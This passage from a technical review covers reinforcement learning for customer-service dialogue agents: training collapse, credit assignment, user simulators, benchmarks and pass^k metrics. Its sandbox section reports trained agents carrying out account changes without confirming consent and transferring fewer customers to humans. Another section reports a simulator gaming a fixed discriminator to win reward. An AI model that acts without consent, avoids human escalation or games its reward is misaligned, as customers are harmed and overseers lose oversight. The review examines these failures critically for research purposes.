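Reinforcement learning can also reduce the variety of attempts it needs to learn from. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a choice between two gambles, a box-pushing puzzle, a walk across slippery ice and a shopping website. Early in training on the gambles, the models wrote varied reasoning before acting. Later they repeated the same phrases, and performance on several tasks collapsed. The researchers call this the "Echo Trap". If a phrase happens to come before a success, training makes it more common. The attempts then become more alike, and the rewards within a group of attempts differ less, so the model has less to learn from.

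A fall in the spread of rewards was an early warning of collapse. On the ice task with PPO, which clips its updates as GRPO does but uses a value network, the spread fell sharply at step 40, while the average reward did not collapse until step 90. Sudden jumps in the size of the gradient usually appeared only when recovery was already unlikely.

The proposed remedy is to train only on tasks with varied outcomes. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the policy solves a task with probability p, the standard deviation of the task's reward is √(p(1 − p)), which is highest when the policy succeeds half the time. On the ice task with PPO, keeping the 75% of tasks with the most varied outcomes extended stable training from 100 to 140 steps, and keeping 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. The full method also removes the KL penalty, but this change is harder to recommend for an agent that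 has to keep writing normal English to customers.

A year later, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, described a collapse that ordinary monitoring misses. Suppose an agent has five stock phrases about checking the rules, and picks one at random whether the customer wants a refund, a new flight or a cancellation. Its reasoning looks varied but contains no information about the case. Write X for the task and Z for the reasoning. Total variety, measured as entropy, splits into two parts:

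H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X).

H(Z|X) measures the variety of reasoning within one task, and I(X;Z) measures how much the reasoning depends on the task. In this example, H(Z|X) is log 5, or 1.61, and I(X;Z) is zero. A developer who tracked only H(Z|X) would not notice that the reasoning doesn't depend on the task.

One way to detect the problem is to compute how likely each piece of reasoning would be under every task in the batch, then count how often the true task ranks first. With 64 tasks, the true task ranks first 1.6% of the time if the reasoning is pure boilerplate. Across the runs studied, the best measure of this kind had a correlation of +0.39 with success, while the entropy measures had correlations between −0.11 and −0.14. The measure is therefore a useful warning sign, but far from a precise predictor of success.

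They trace the collapse to tasks whose rewards barely vary. Before normalization, the task's contribution to the update is at most a constant times the standard deviation of its rewards, √Var(R|X). The KL penalty and the bonus for varied output apply to every conversation regardless of reward, so they dominate when the standard deviation is small. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes this shrinkage in groups with mixed rewards and may be one reason filtering helps it less. The division cannot recover a signal when all the rewards in a group are identical.

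Filtering out low-variance tasks raised the peak success of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with PPO by an average of 6.9 points across four puzzle and mathematics tasks. Most of the gain came from the box-pushing puzzle, where success rose from 12.9% to 28.9%. With GRPO, three tasks improved and the ice task got 3.0 points worse. The average gain was 2.4 points when calculated from the individual results, although the paper reports 3.7. The advantage of filtering also disappeared when 80% or more of the movement on the ice was random. This randomness is relevant to customer service because a simulated customer behaves differently from one attempt to the next, so a mix of successes and failures on the same task may reflect luck with the customer.

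Neither of these studies involved conversations with customers, but Bao and colleagues saw a related failure in booking conversations. In about 70% of the conversations during GRPO training, the agent repeated an identical tool call. Of those conversations, 77–84% reached the 16-turn limit, compared with 27–41% of the rest. In a version where the agent also wrote notes to itself, one of three runs collapsed after step 80, and its success rate on test tasks fell to about 10%.

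### Credit in long conversations

Training conversations in *MUA-RL* averaged 21 to 23 turns, and GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same advantage. Zhao, Wen and colleagues tried to separate good turns from bad ones using the customer's next reply, in a method called Feedback-Aware Credit Assignment (FACA). Their simulated customer attaches a hidden label to each message. Supplying a requested detail, agreeing or ending the conversation counts as +1. Asking for clarification, objecting or changing one's mind counts as −1, and a vague reply counts as 0. FACA normalises these labels across attempts that have reached the same turn and adds half the result to the usual advantage.

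The table applies this to one turn of the earlier refund example, with invented replies.

| Attempt | Final reward | GRPO advantage | Customer's next reply | Normalised reply score | Advantage for this turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1 | Gives the order number (+1) | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | Gives the order number (+1) | +0.58 | −0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | Asks what the agent means (−1) | −1.73 | −1.87 |
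| 4 | 1 | +1 | Gives the order number (+1) | +0.58 | +1.29 |

The second attempt failed, but this turn went well, so it gets less blame than the confusing question in the third attempt. Replies can also provide a training signal when all the attempts have the same outcome.

FACA raised the average across nine domains from 34.7% to 40.6% for the 8B model and from 42.5% to 52.7% for the 14B model. Much of the gain came from telecom, where customers change settings on their own phones and report what happened. The 14B model's success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on τ²-bench telecom but fell from 69.0% to 62.3% on τ²-bench retail. In a single-run comparison using the 8B model, randomising the labels or moving them by one turn eliminated the gain, so the benefit seems to come from what the customer said in response to each turn.

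Real customers don't label their messages, and their reactions can reward the wrong behaviour. If a customer objects when the agent correctly refuses a refund, the agent receives a score of −1. This encourages it to give in, as with booking assistants trained on approval, although the final reward still has more influence overall. *UserRL* found that scoring whole conversations worked better than giving turns different credit. This may be compatible with FACA's findings, since FACA keeps the whole-conversation score and only adjusts it.

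### Customers whose replies are incomplete

Simulated customers usually answer every question fully, so an agent trained with them might stop asking for missing details. To study the effect of missing information, Bao and colleagues randomly replaced sentences in the simulated customer's replies with an "inaudible" marker, each with a probability of up to 40%. The customer model received no signal that anything had been lost.

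At the 40% setting, the 4B model trained with complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on retail tasks and from 85.5% to 74.6% on bookings. Training with equally incomplete replies didn't help, as those policies scored 39.2% on retail tasks and 74.8% on bookings. Mixing levels of incompleteness during training, or increasing it gradually, changed scores by no more than the variation between training runs.

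Asking too few questions doesn't appear to be the main cause. When a prompt warned the booking agent that replies might be incomplete, the agent asked about five times as often after a gap, but the success of the policy trained with complete replies fell by only 1.2 points. The researchers also copied 150 booking conversations at points where a useful detail seemed to have been lost, and continued them in different ways. Restoring the missing reply raised the average reward by 11.0 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it recovered 4.5 of those points, and asking after every gap recovered only 1.3. A later audit found errors in how the conversations had been selected. In the 105 correctly labelled conversations, asking once recovered about a quarter of the loss.

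The agent seems to have trouble telling which missing details matter. When the researchers asked the 4B models which booking details the customer hadn't yet given, the models flagged 62–65% of the missing details but also 53–58% of those the customer had already given.

The remedy, called STAGPO, has the agent write a hidden note before each action, listing what the task requires, what is missing and what the last tool calls returned. The program finds turns from different attempts with matching notes and compares how those attempts ended. For example, three attempts might reach a point where the agent knows the area, food type and party size but not the day. Two ask for the day and later succeed, while the third tries to book without it and fails. In the paper's worked example, the failed attempt's advantage at this turn goes from −1 to −2.09, so training penalizes this turn more than the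 rest of the conversation.

With 40% of sentences hidden, the 2B model succeeded in 76.8% of bookings after this training, compared with 62.5% for GRPO from the same supervised start. The ranges over three runs, 75.7–77.4% and 55.8–69.6%, don't overlap. The success rate was only 60.1% when the notes were written without comparing matching turns, so the comparison accounts for the improvement. The evidence from retail is much weaker. The gain over GRPO with the same supervised start was 1.0 point (40.6% against 39.6%), and the new method also had a more detailed reward. The paper's reported gain of 16.6 points is over a GRPO policy that had no supervised start.

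### Harmful commands and the limits of a sandbox

Training also made agents less careful about confirming changes with the customer. Bao and colleagues looked at retail conversations in which the customer's "yes" to a proposed change had been lost. The untrained 4B model asked again 74% of the time and went ahead 18% of the time. After reinforcement learning with complete replies, it went ahead 78% of the time. Going ahead led to the correct database and the full reward because the simulated customer had agreed, but a real customer might have said "no".

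Researchers can let an agent make such mistakes during training because its commands run in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the service's software and data. In the 8B training run that Zhao, Wen and colleagues logged, at least 4,240 of 15,360 conversations failed, counting only groups in which all eight attempts failed. In some of these the agent will have done nothing, but no company could let it practise refunds on real accounts in the rest. A sandbox prevents this damage only if it contains every tool. If one tool still sends real emails or charges real cards, the agent will do the same when it tries that tool during training.

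A policy trained in a sandbox can also learn a bad habit and keep it after release, and the usual reward may not detect it. An agent that cancels the wrong order and then restores it can leave the database as required, although a real customer might already have received a cancellation notice. In their retail experiments, Bao and colleagues deducted 0.05 from the STAGPO reward for each tool call that returned an error, but this penalty misses any forbidden refund that the software accepts. They acknowledge that their rewards don't measure whether the agent confirms before acting. A developer could add that check to the reward, or write code that blocks any refund the customer hasn't approved and keep it in place after training.

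The reward can also discourage an agent from getting help. During training in *MUA-RL*, agents made fewer and fewer calls to the tool that transfers a customer to a human. The researchers interpret this as less reliance on tools that contribute little. But if a transfer earns no reward and a wrong refund carries no penalty, even a 10% chance of success gives an attempt a higher expected reward than a transfer. If success earns 1 point, deducting 1 point for a wrong change would favor an attempt only when the agent is more likely to succeed than to fail.

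## Changing the simulator, the noise level and the users

Most of the gains from reinforcement learning in the earlier sections were measured with the simulator that trained the policy, or with one built from the same data. A company also needs to know how the policy will cope with a worse phone line, less cooperative customers and real people. Studies that changed these conditions have mostly produced discouraging results. In one, a policy that succeeded in 97.5% of conversations with its own simulator did worse with real people than a policy that succeeded in only 90% with its own simulator.

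### The PyDial benchmark

Casanueva and colleagues built the PyDial benchmark because researchers usually tested a dialogue policy in only one or two settings. Its 18 tasks combine three domains with six environments. The domains are Cambridge restaurants, San Francisco restaurants and laptops, where users can set 3, 6 and 11 search constraints respectively. The environments differ in three ways:

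- The semantic error rate is 0%, 15% or 30%.
- Action masks are on in four environments and off in two.
- The simulated users are "unfriendly" in one environment, which means that they volunteer almost no information.

The researchers trained each algorithm on each task with ten random seeds. A *random seed* is a number that fixes the chance events in a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the actions tried during exploration. The researchers then tested each trained policy in 500 conversations. The paper describes no supervised stage for any of the policies, so the benchmark measures reinforcement learning without demonstrations and does not show whether a supervised start would have made the policies more robust.

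The table gives average success rates. The domain columns are for policies with 4,000 training conversations.

| Policy | Cambridge | San Francisco | Laptops | All tasks, after 1,000 | All tasks, after 4,000 | All tasks, after 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 94.4% | 81.7% | 66.1% | 75.8% | 80.7% | 80.2% |
| Natural gradient | 87.6% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 70.0% | 77.2% | 66.0% |
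| Deep Q-network | 91.3% | 66.3% | 61.0% | 58.2% | 72.9% | 78.5% |
| Actor-critic | 72.8% | 38.2% | 34.9% | 39.7% | 48.6% | 47.0% |
| Handwritten rules | 96.5% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |

After 4,000 conversations, no learned policy had a higher success rate than the handwritten one on any of the 18 tasks, though the Gaussian process tied with it on one. But the learned policies earned more reward on three noisy Cambridge tasks because their conversations were shorter. The reward was 20 points for success minus the number of turns, so the average length is 20 times the success rate minus the average reward. At a 15% error rate with masks, this gives 6.8 turns for the Q-network and 8.3 for the handwritten policy.

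The ranking of the algorithms depends on how long they are trained. The natural-gradient method ranked second after 4,000 conversations and third after 10,000. On one San Francisco task, its success rate fell from 61.7% to 28.0% between those two points. Casanueva and colleagues suggest that it got worse because they had tuned its settings for 4,000 conversations.

The ranking of the methods also depends on the users and the masks. On laptops at a 15% error rate, unfriendly users cut the Gaussian process's success from 68.3% to 39.5%, while the natural-gradient method barely changed (76.6% to 75.8%). Removing the masks on laptops without noise hurt the natural-gradient method more, cutting its success from 91.4% to 55.1%, while the Gaussian process fell only from 89.1% to 82.3%. The Q-network improved on San Francisco restaurants without masks, from 65.0% to 84.3%. The masks may have blocked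 some useful actions, but chance is at least as likely an explanation, since the researchers describe the Q-network as highly unstable in the larger domains.

The spread between seeds appears only as shading on graphs for one of the six environments, which makes small differences hard to judge. A success rate near 80%, measured over 500 test conversations, has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If all ten runs produced equally good policies, the standard error of their average would be about 0.6 points. But if the policies' true success rates varied with a standard deviation of 15 points, it would be nearly 5. In that case, the natural-gradient method's lead over the Gaussian process on San Francisco restaurants at a 15% error rate (84.6% against 81.6%) could easily be luck.

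Casanueva and colleagues also trained policies at one error rate and tested them at another. A Gaussian process policy trained without noise earned an average reward of 13.5 on Cambridge restaurants when tested without noise, but −4.3 at a 30% error rate. On San Francisco restaurants, its reward at 30% was −12.3. The natural-gradient method lost much less. After training without noise, it earned 7.0 and 4.3 at 30% in the two domains, close to the 8.0 and 3.9 it earned after training at that error rate.

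This qualifies the Gaussian process's good results under noise in the Cambridge group's follow-up experiments, where the policies were trained at a 15% error rate. Training with noise was also the safer choice in PyDial. After training at a 30% error rate, the Gaussian process still had a reward of 11.9 on Cambridge restaurants when tested without noise. PyDial's three noise levels also used error models fitted to different data, so moving a policy between them changed how the confidence scores behaved as well as the number of errors.

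### Six simulators, six systems

All of PyDial's simulated users follow the same kind of rules, even when they are unfriendly. Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, built six simulators for restaurant search and trained one system with each. In three, handwritten rules chose the user's next action based on an agenda of things to find out, while in the other three a network learned to choose it from recorded conversations. The simulators also differed in whether they used templates, retrieved recorded sentences or generated new ones. One of the learned simulators used a single network both to choose the action and to write the sentence.

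The systems learned by policy gradient, and again the paper describes no supervised stage for the policy. Each system then had 200 conversations with each of the six simulators, and 100 paid workers tested it. The workers said whether the system had solved their problem, and a partial solution counted as half.

| Simulator used in training | Success with that simulator | Average success with the other five | Problem solved, according to people |
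|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, template sentences | 97.5% | 78.9% | 81.4% ± 6 |
| Rules, retrieved sentences | 90.0% | 94.3% | 90.6% ± 5 |
| Rules, generated sentences | 95.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% ± 5 |
| Learned, template sentences | 99.0% | 54.1% | 78.1% ± 7 |
| Learned, retrieved sentences | 93.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% ± 5 |
| Learned, single network | 77.0% | 39.9% | 60.7% ± 6 |

The system with the best score on its own simulator (99.0%) was second worst with people. A high score on a policy's own simulator doesn't show whether the policy is good at the task, has adapted to that simulator's behavior, or was tested on a simulator that is easy to satisfy. For example, the rule-based simulator had a vocabulary of 383 words with retrieved sentences, against 180 with templates. The system trained with the larger vocabulary did worse in simulation, but the share of people's problems it solved was 9.2 percentage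 points higher. The 95% margins of error on the two results combine to about 7.8 points, so this difference is probably real.

Across the six systems, average scores with the other five simulators predicted the results from people better than success with the training simulator did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.68. Much of the 0.68 is due to the weakest system. Without it, the correlation is −0.76 for the training simulator and 0.82 for the other simulators. Five or six systems are far too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that the usual test, with the training simulator, can rank systems in the wrong order.

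Unseen simulators were less reliable for predicting the level of success. Systems trained with learned simulators succeeded in 20% to 36% of conversations with the rule-based ones, yet people reported much better results. Shi and colleagues traced part of the problem to users who ask whether anything else is available. The rule-based simulators had an explicit rule for asking this, but the learned ones seldom asked, so systems trained with them had little practice at offering an alternative. This weakness lowers success more with a simulator that often asks for alternatives than with people who rarely ask.

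Ten volunteers also read conversations from each simulator and rated them. They gave the learned simulator with templates the highest overall score, 4.74, and the rule-based simulator with generated sentences one of the lowest, 3.36. Yet training with the rule-based simulator produced a much better system. For training, covering the situations people create seems to matter more than producing conversations that read well. This conclusion is tentative because the paper reports only one trained system for each simulator, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

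### Complete systems with simulated and human users

Neither of those studies tested a policy trained in both stages. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) tested one in *Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?* as part of a larger comparison on MultiWOZ, the corpus of tourist enquiries. They assembled complete systems from published components and ran them with a rule-based simulator that reads and writes ordinary sentences. To succeed, a system had to find a suitable place or train and give all the details the user had asked for. The researchers then had 100 paid workers talk to each of five systems and judge whether it had completed the task.

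Two of the five used the latent-action policy of Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi, which had learned from human clerks and then from reinforcement learning.

| System | Success with simulator | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Separate components, handwritten policy | 80.9% | 62% |
| Single network (DAMD), imitation only | 48.5% | 23% |
| Latent-action policy, separate understanding component | 47.7% | 23% |
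| Latent-action policy, neural state tracker | 40.4% | 14% |
| Handwritten policy, neural state tracker | 27.8% | 27% |

The latent-action policy had scored 79.2% on the standard MultiWOZ test, where mistakes don't carry over to later turns. In a complete system, its success rate fell to 47.7% with a simulator and 23% with people. On tasks that involved three services, such as a hotel, a restaurant and a train, neither latent-action system achieved any of 100 simulated goals.

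The last two rows of the table allow a closer comparison, because both systems use the same tracker. The latent-action policy was 12.6 points ahead of the handwritten one with the simulator, so a developer who relied on the simulator would have chosen it. But with people it was 13 points behind, a difference of about 2.3 standard errors.

The reinforcement stage doesn't explain the whole fall, since DAMD had no such stage and also lost about half of its success with people. Takanobu and colleagues attribute the general decline to the variety of human language, because the systems and the simulator had learned from the same limited corpus. The policies that write their own sentences may be especially sensitive to this. Separating this cause from the effect of the reinforcement stage would require testing a latent-action policy that had only the supervised stage, which the study didn't do.

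The researchers also calculated the correlation between simulated and human results for each system. They conclude from these correlations, which ranged from 0.46 to 0.72, that simulation is a valid alternative to human testing in early development. That seems reasonable for finding obvious failures. But correlations within each system can't show whether the simulator ranks different systems correctly, and among the four weaker systems, the one that scored lowest with the simulator did best with people.

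Tests of single components were no better at predicting how well a whole system would perform. One sentence generator matched human wording more closely than a simple retrieval method (BLEU 51.6 against 33.1), but when Takanobu and colleagues used it in place of the retrieval method in the best system, simulated success fell from 80.9% to 43.0%. They suspect that missing or redundant details hurt the user more than unusual wording. Replacing the best system's handwritten policy with GDPL, a policy trained by reinforcement learning, reduced success from 80.9% to 54.1%. Among state trackers, TRADE was more accurate than SUMBT (48.6% against 46.7% of turns completely right), but the system using it succeeded less often (22.4% against 27.8%).

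### Language models as simulated users

Customer-service agents now train mostly with language models playing the customer. These models understand far more than the older simulators and write fluently, but they tend to make the agent's job too easy. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared an agent's results with simulated and real users on τ-bench, whose retail and airline tasks the previous section described. The agent, based on GPT-5.5, succeeded with 63.6% of real users. With three leading commercial models as the user, it succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of conversations. Two small open models made the job too hard, and the agent's success rate with them was about 48%.

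The researchers' explanation is that developers train assistants to be helpful and explicit, and an assistant playing a customer keeps these habits. It answers every question, states its needs clearly and doesn't lose patience.

An easy customer also limits what the agent can learn, because GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all succeed. If every task had a success rate of 84%, all eight attempts would succeed in about 25% of groups. At 63.6%, they would in fewer than 3%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures only illustrate the effect. An agent that trains with overly cooperative customers will get less practice with the conversations that go wrong in service.

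An average can hide errors in difficulty that point in different directions, so Phan and colleagues also group the tasks by difficulty and compare the success rates within each group:

ECE = Σ_g w_g |s_g − h_g|.

ECE stands for *expected calibration error*. For difficulty group g, w_g is the group's share of the tasks, and s_g and h_g are the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the agent succeeds on 95% of them in simulation and 90% with people. The other half are hard, and it succeeds on 70% of them in simulation and 40% with people. The error is then 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.30, or 0.175. When GPT-5.5 simulated the users, the error was 0.188.

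Training a model on what real users write makes it sound more natural but can make it worse at pursuing a goal. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, measured both qualities in conversations with a general assistant. GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to act as a user, kept to its task well, but only 10.2% of its conversations passed a test of naturalness. Models trained to imitate users passed more often but left out more of what they were supposed to ask for. Such omissions are a serious problem when testing an agent, because if the simulated customer never mentions the date, the agent will book the wrong day and appear to have failed.

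The researchers' own simulator, UserLM-2.0, began with imitation and then learned by GRPO, which makes it another case of two-stage training. Its reward was

r = quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 1 if the conversation avoids basic faults such as copying out the task description, and 0 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's needs that the messages expressed. Naturalness is 1 if a separate network, the *discriminator*, classifies the messages as real, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once every need has come up and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon. A complete but artificial conversation scores 1.2, a natural one that stops after half the needs scores 1.3, and one that is both complete and natural scores the maximum of 2.2.

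When the discriminator stayed fixed, the simulator learned within 75 training steps to fool it by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Gul and colleagues solved this by retraining the discriminator every 25 steps on the simulator's latest conversations. The final simulator produced a valid conversation 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the strongest earlier one. More than half of its conversations still failed a fairly lenient standard, which allowed a conversation to omit a fifth of the user's needs and required it to pass only one of three tests of naturalness.

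Simulated users can also drift out of character. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues reduced such inconsistencies by more than 55% in simulated chat, teaching and counselling (*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, 2025), but they didn't study booking or customer service.

### Whether a more realistic simulator trains a better agent

Phan and colleagues went on to train agents with a simulator of their own, also called MIMESIS. They built it in three steps:

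1. A language model learned to predict the user's next message from 21.2 million examples.
2. It trained on 2,155 conversations in which people had recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. The model learned to write a private thought before each message, which the agent never sees.
3. It learned by reinforcement learning on a mixture of tasks, including one that rewarded 13 kinds of realistic behaviour. Examples are judging an answer by a standard the user never stated, adding requirements late in the conversation and ignoring a clarifying question.

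With the 9-billion-parameter version as the user, the expected calibration error on τ-bench was 0.069, compared with 0.135 for the best-calibrated earlier simulator. This is good evidence that this simulator reproduces the difficulty of real users better than a prompted assistant does. A possible weakness is that consistency with the customer's records and the company's policies makes up only 10% of the reward for the 13 behaviours. A simulated customer could contradict the records and policies and still earn 90% of the reward, and the agent would then have to deal with confusion caused by the simulator.

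The researchers trained two agents with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. They then tested both agents in eight settings like those of *UserRL*, three of which they had kept out of training, with nine simulators that neither agent had trained with. The agent trained with GPT-5.5 averaged 26.10, and the agent trained with MIMESIS averaged 29.54. The MIMESIS agent scored higher with all nine simulators, by between 1.46 and 4.55 points. It led by 4.25 points with GPT-5.6, even though familiarity with the previous version might have favoured the GPT-5.5 agent.

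The nine comparisons are not fully independent, because they all test the same trained agents. If the MIMESIS training run went well by chance, its agent would probably do better with every simulator, and the comparison doesn't include the spread between training runs. Five of the nine test simulators are general assistants, the kind of model that made τ-bench too easy. The main results include no test of the trained agents with people.

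The reason for the improvement is also uncertain, because MIMESIS users are both more realistic and more difficult than GPT-5.5's. Difficulty alone doesn't guarantee a better agent, since Bao and colleagues gained nothing by training agents with incomplete customer replies. A run with a difficult but unrealistic simulator would help separate the two explanations. Phan and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to the most important test. In it, Suh and colleagues (2026) kept the training method fixed, varied the simulator and tested the resulting assistants with 283 people.

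### A test plan

Suppose a developer has a restaurant-booking policy that learned from demonstrations and wants to know whether reinforcement learning improves it. A convincing test could work as follows:

1. Run the whole training process with ten seeds. Keep the supervised policy from each run as well as the final one, which gives ten pairs.
2. Before training, set aside three simulators of different kinds: one with handwritten rules, one prompted language model and one trained on human conversations. Don't use them to adjust settings or to decide when to stop.
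3. Train at a 15% semantic error rate. Test all 20 policies at 0%, 15%, 30% and 45%, with the training simulator and with each of the other three. Changing one condition at a time shows which one causes a fall, and changing both shows whether the effects add up. For typed conversations, hide parts of the user's replies instead.
4. Assign people to policies at random, give them tasks from the same list, and judge success by the booking record. One conversation per person is enough to measure average success, though not whether a policy would succeed every time.
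5. Report the gain and its confidence interval for every condition, including the worst one.

With 500 conversations per policy in each of the 16 conditions, the simulated part takes 160,000 conversations. That is practical for a small network but expensive for a language-model agent, so the developer of such an agent might have to use fewer conversations and noise levels.

The number of people depends on the smallest gain worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each policy needs about

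n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

conversations. An improvement from 70% to 80% needs about 290 per policy, and one from 75% to 80% needs about 1,090. With 100 people per system, as in the studies by Shi and Takanobu, a test near 75% success can reliably detect only differences of about 17 points.

This formula compares two particular policies. A claim about the training method must also allow for differences between seeds. The developer should calculate the gain g for each of the m pairs and use

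average gain ± t × s/√m,

where s is the standard deviation of the gains and t is the multiplier from Student's t-distribution, which is larger when there are fewer pairs. The table assumes success rates of 70% and 80% and a true gain that varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points.

| Pairs of policies | People per policy | Total conversations | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
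| 1 | 300 | 600 | 10 ± 6.9 points, for this pair only |
| 3 | 100 | 600 | 10 ± 21.2 points |
| 10 | 30 | 600 | 10 ± 9.0 points |
| 10 | 60 | 1,200 | 10 ± 7.1 points |
| 20 | 30 | 1,200 | 10 ± 5.9 points |

With a fixed number of conversations, spreading people over more training runs is better than having more people test each policy. Three runs, a common number in recent work on language-model agents, leave an uncertainty interval so wide that a measured 10-point gain could be a loss. A company that can do only one training run can still test the policy it plans to release, but the next run may turn out differently.

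The simulated tests should come first, since they are cheaper and may reveal faults before anyone pays for human callers. If the policy fails with only one of the unseen simulators, the developer should read those conversations before rejecting it, because the simulator may have failed to state the user's goal.

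## Measuring whether an agent succeeds every time

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent that handled a request correctly today would handle it correctly tomorrow. An agent with a 60% average may always solve the same 60% of tasks, or it may have a 60% chance on each one. *τ-bench*, released in June 2024 by Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, distinguishes these cases by running each task several times. Several of the studies already described used its tasks for training or testing. Repeated attempts are a good way to measure consistency, but the original tasks had serious faults. In the airline domain, a program that did nothing had a better repeated-attempt score than the leading agents of 2024.

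### From the company policy to the final database

The airline agent has a written company policy and 13 tools, six of which change data. According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, the database behind them holds 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. In one of the 50 airline tasks, a customer contacts the airline about a delayed flight that he doesn't want to change or cancel. A correct attempt goes like this:

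1. A language model playing the customer receives private instructions about who he is and what he wants, and starts the conversation.
2. The agent looks up his account and his reservation.
3. The agent applies the policy, which allows compensation for a delay only after the customer has changed or cancelled the reservation. It therefore doesn't issue a certificate.
4. When the conversation ends, the scoring program compares the database with the one that the *reference answer* would produce. The reference answer is a list of tool calls that an annotator judged correct. Here it contains only lookups, so the database should be unchanged, and an agent that issued a $150 certificate would fail.

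Other tasks require a change, such as moving a trip to the next day on the same flight numbers and using a particular gift card. A wrong date or the wrong card counts as a failure. For some tasks, the program also checks the agent's messages for required text. The score is 1 or 0, and the agent's claim to have made a change does not affect it. A polite refusal can score 1 even if the customer is unhappy.

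### All attempts or at least one

Suppose an agent solves task i with probability p_i on each independent attempt. *Pass^k* is the probability that it solves a task in all k attempts, which is p_i^k averaged over the tasks. *Pass@k* is the probability that it solves a task in at least one of k attempts, which is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k averaged over the tasks.

To estimate them from c successes in n attempts at a task, write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n:

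pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

The first formula gives the share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded. With three successes in four attempts, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.75 would give about 0.56 for pass^2. This estimate is too high on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square.

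Pass@k suits programming because a developer can test ten drafts and keep one that works, but a customer-service agent can't issue a refund ten times and keep only the best attempt. The table compares two agents that both have an average success rate of 60%.

| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass^8 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task with probability 0.6 | 60% | 36% | 13% | 2% | 97% |
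| Always solves 60% of tasks, never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Pass^k is useful because it shows how predictable an agent's failures are. A company can find the tasks that the second agent never solves and send them to its staff, but the first agent might fail at any task. *What Tau-Bench Actually Measures*, an article from Future AGI, which sells evaluation software, justifies pass^k differently, by pointing out that a support agent gets one attempt with each of ten customers. This reason isn't quite right, because if each customer brings a randomly chosen task, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, with either agent, and both agents fail 40% of customers on average.

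### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table gives some of Sierra's published scores. The last column is the fourth power of pass^1, which is what pass^4 would be if every task were equally hard.

| Tasks | Agent | pass^1 | pass^4 | If equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench airline, 2024 | GPT-4o | 42.0% | 20.0% | 3.1% |
| τ-bench airline, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 22.5% | 4.5% |
| τ-bench retail, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.2% | 46.2% | 22.9% |
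| τ³-bench banking, March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| τ³-bench banking, later update | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

In every row, pass^4 is far above the last column, so the real agents fall between the two invented ones. Future AGI fitted the Claude scores with a simple model in which the agent always solves some tasks and has the same lower chance of solving each of the others. In the best fit, the agent always solves about 23% of airline tasks and 45% of retail tasks. The company rightly calls this illustrative, since other models would fit the same few numbers.

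The banking tasks come from the benchmark's third version, τ³-bench, which Sierra released on 18 March 2026. In Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the agent must search 698 company documents for the rules and some of the tools. A task requires information from 18.6 documents on average. In one task, the customer disputes a transaction and also wants a higher credit limit, and the agent must discover that the two policies affect each other and that the order in which it handles the two requests matters.

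EvalScope's *tau3 bench*, a guide to running the benchmark, lists 97 banking tasks. The scores are therefore consistent with 9 tasks solved in all four attempts at launch and 20 in the later, undated update. Some of the gain may come from Sierra's changes to the test conditions rather than from the newer model, since the update used maximum reasoning effort and let each model choose its own search method.

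For the older airline, retail and telecom tasks, Sierra says that leading models "routinely" exceed 80% on a single attempt. A single-attempt rate of 80% is compatible with a pass^4 anywhere from 41% to 80%. Agents do worse in spoken conversations. On Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, text agents with reasoning score about 85%, while three commercial voice agents score 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with realistic noise and interruptions. The voice agents often misheard a name or email address while checking the caller's identity, after which the rest of the task failed.

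High consistency does not mean that an agent performs well, because an agent can fail consistently. *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page on a Princeton University leaderboard, rates how closely the outcomes of repeated runs agree. An agent with 32.1% accuracy scored higher for consistency (0.69) than one with 80.8% accuracy (0.65). Pass^k avoids this problem because it gives no credit for repeated failures.

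### Single-attempt gains from reinforcement learning

The gains from reinforcement learning described earlier don't show whether training made agents more consistent, because Zhao, Wen and colleagues tested each trained model once per task. Their scores are therefore pass^1. *Prefix Executability* (2026) says of its own single-run tests that one run per task gives no estimate of how much the outcome varies between runs.

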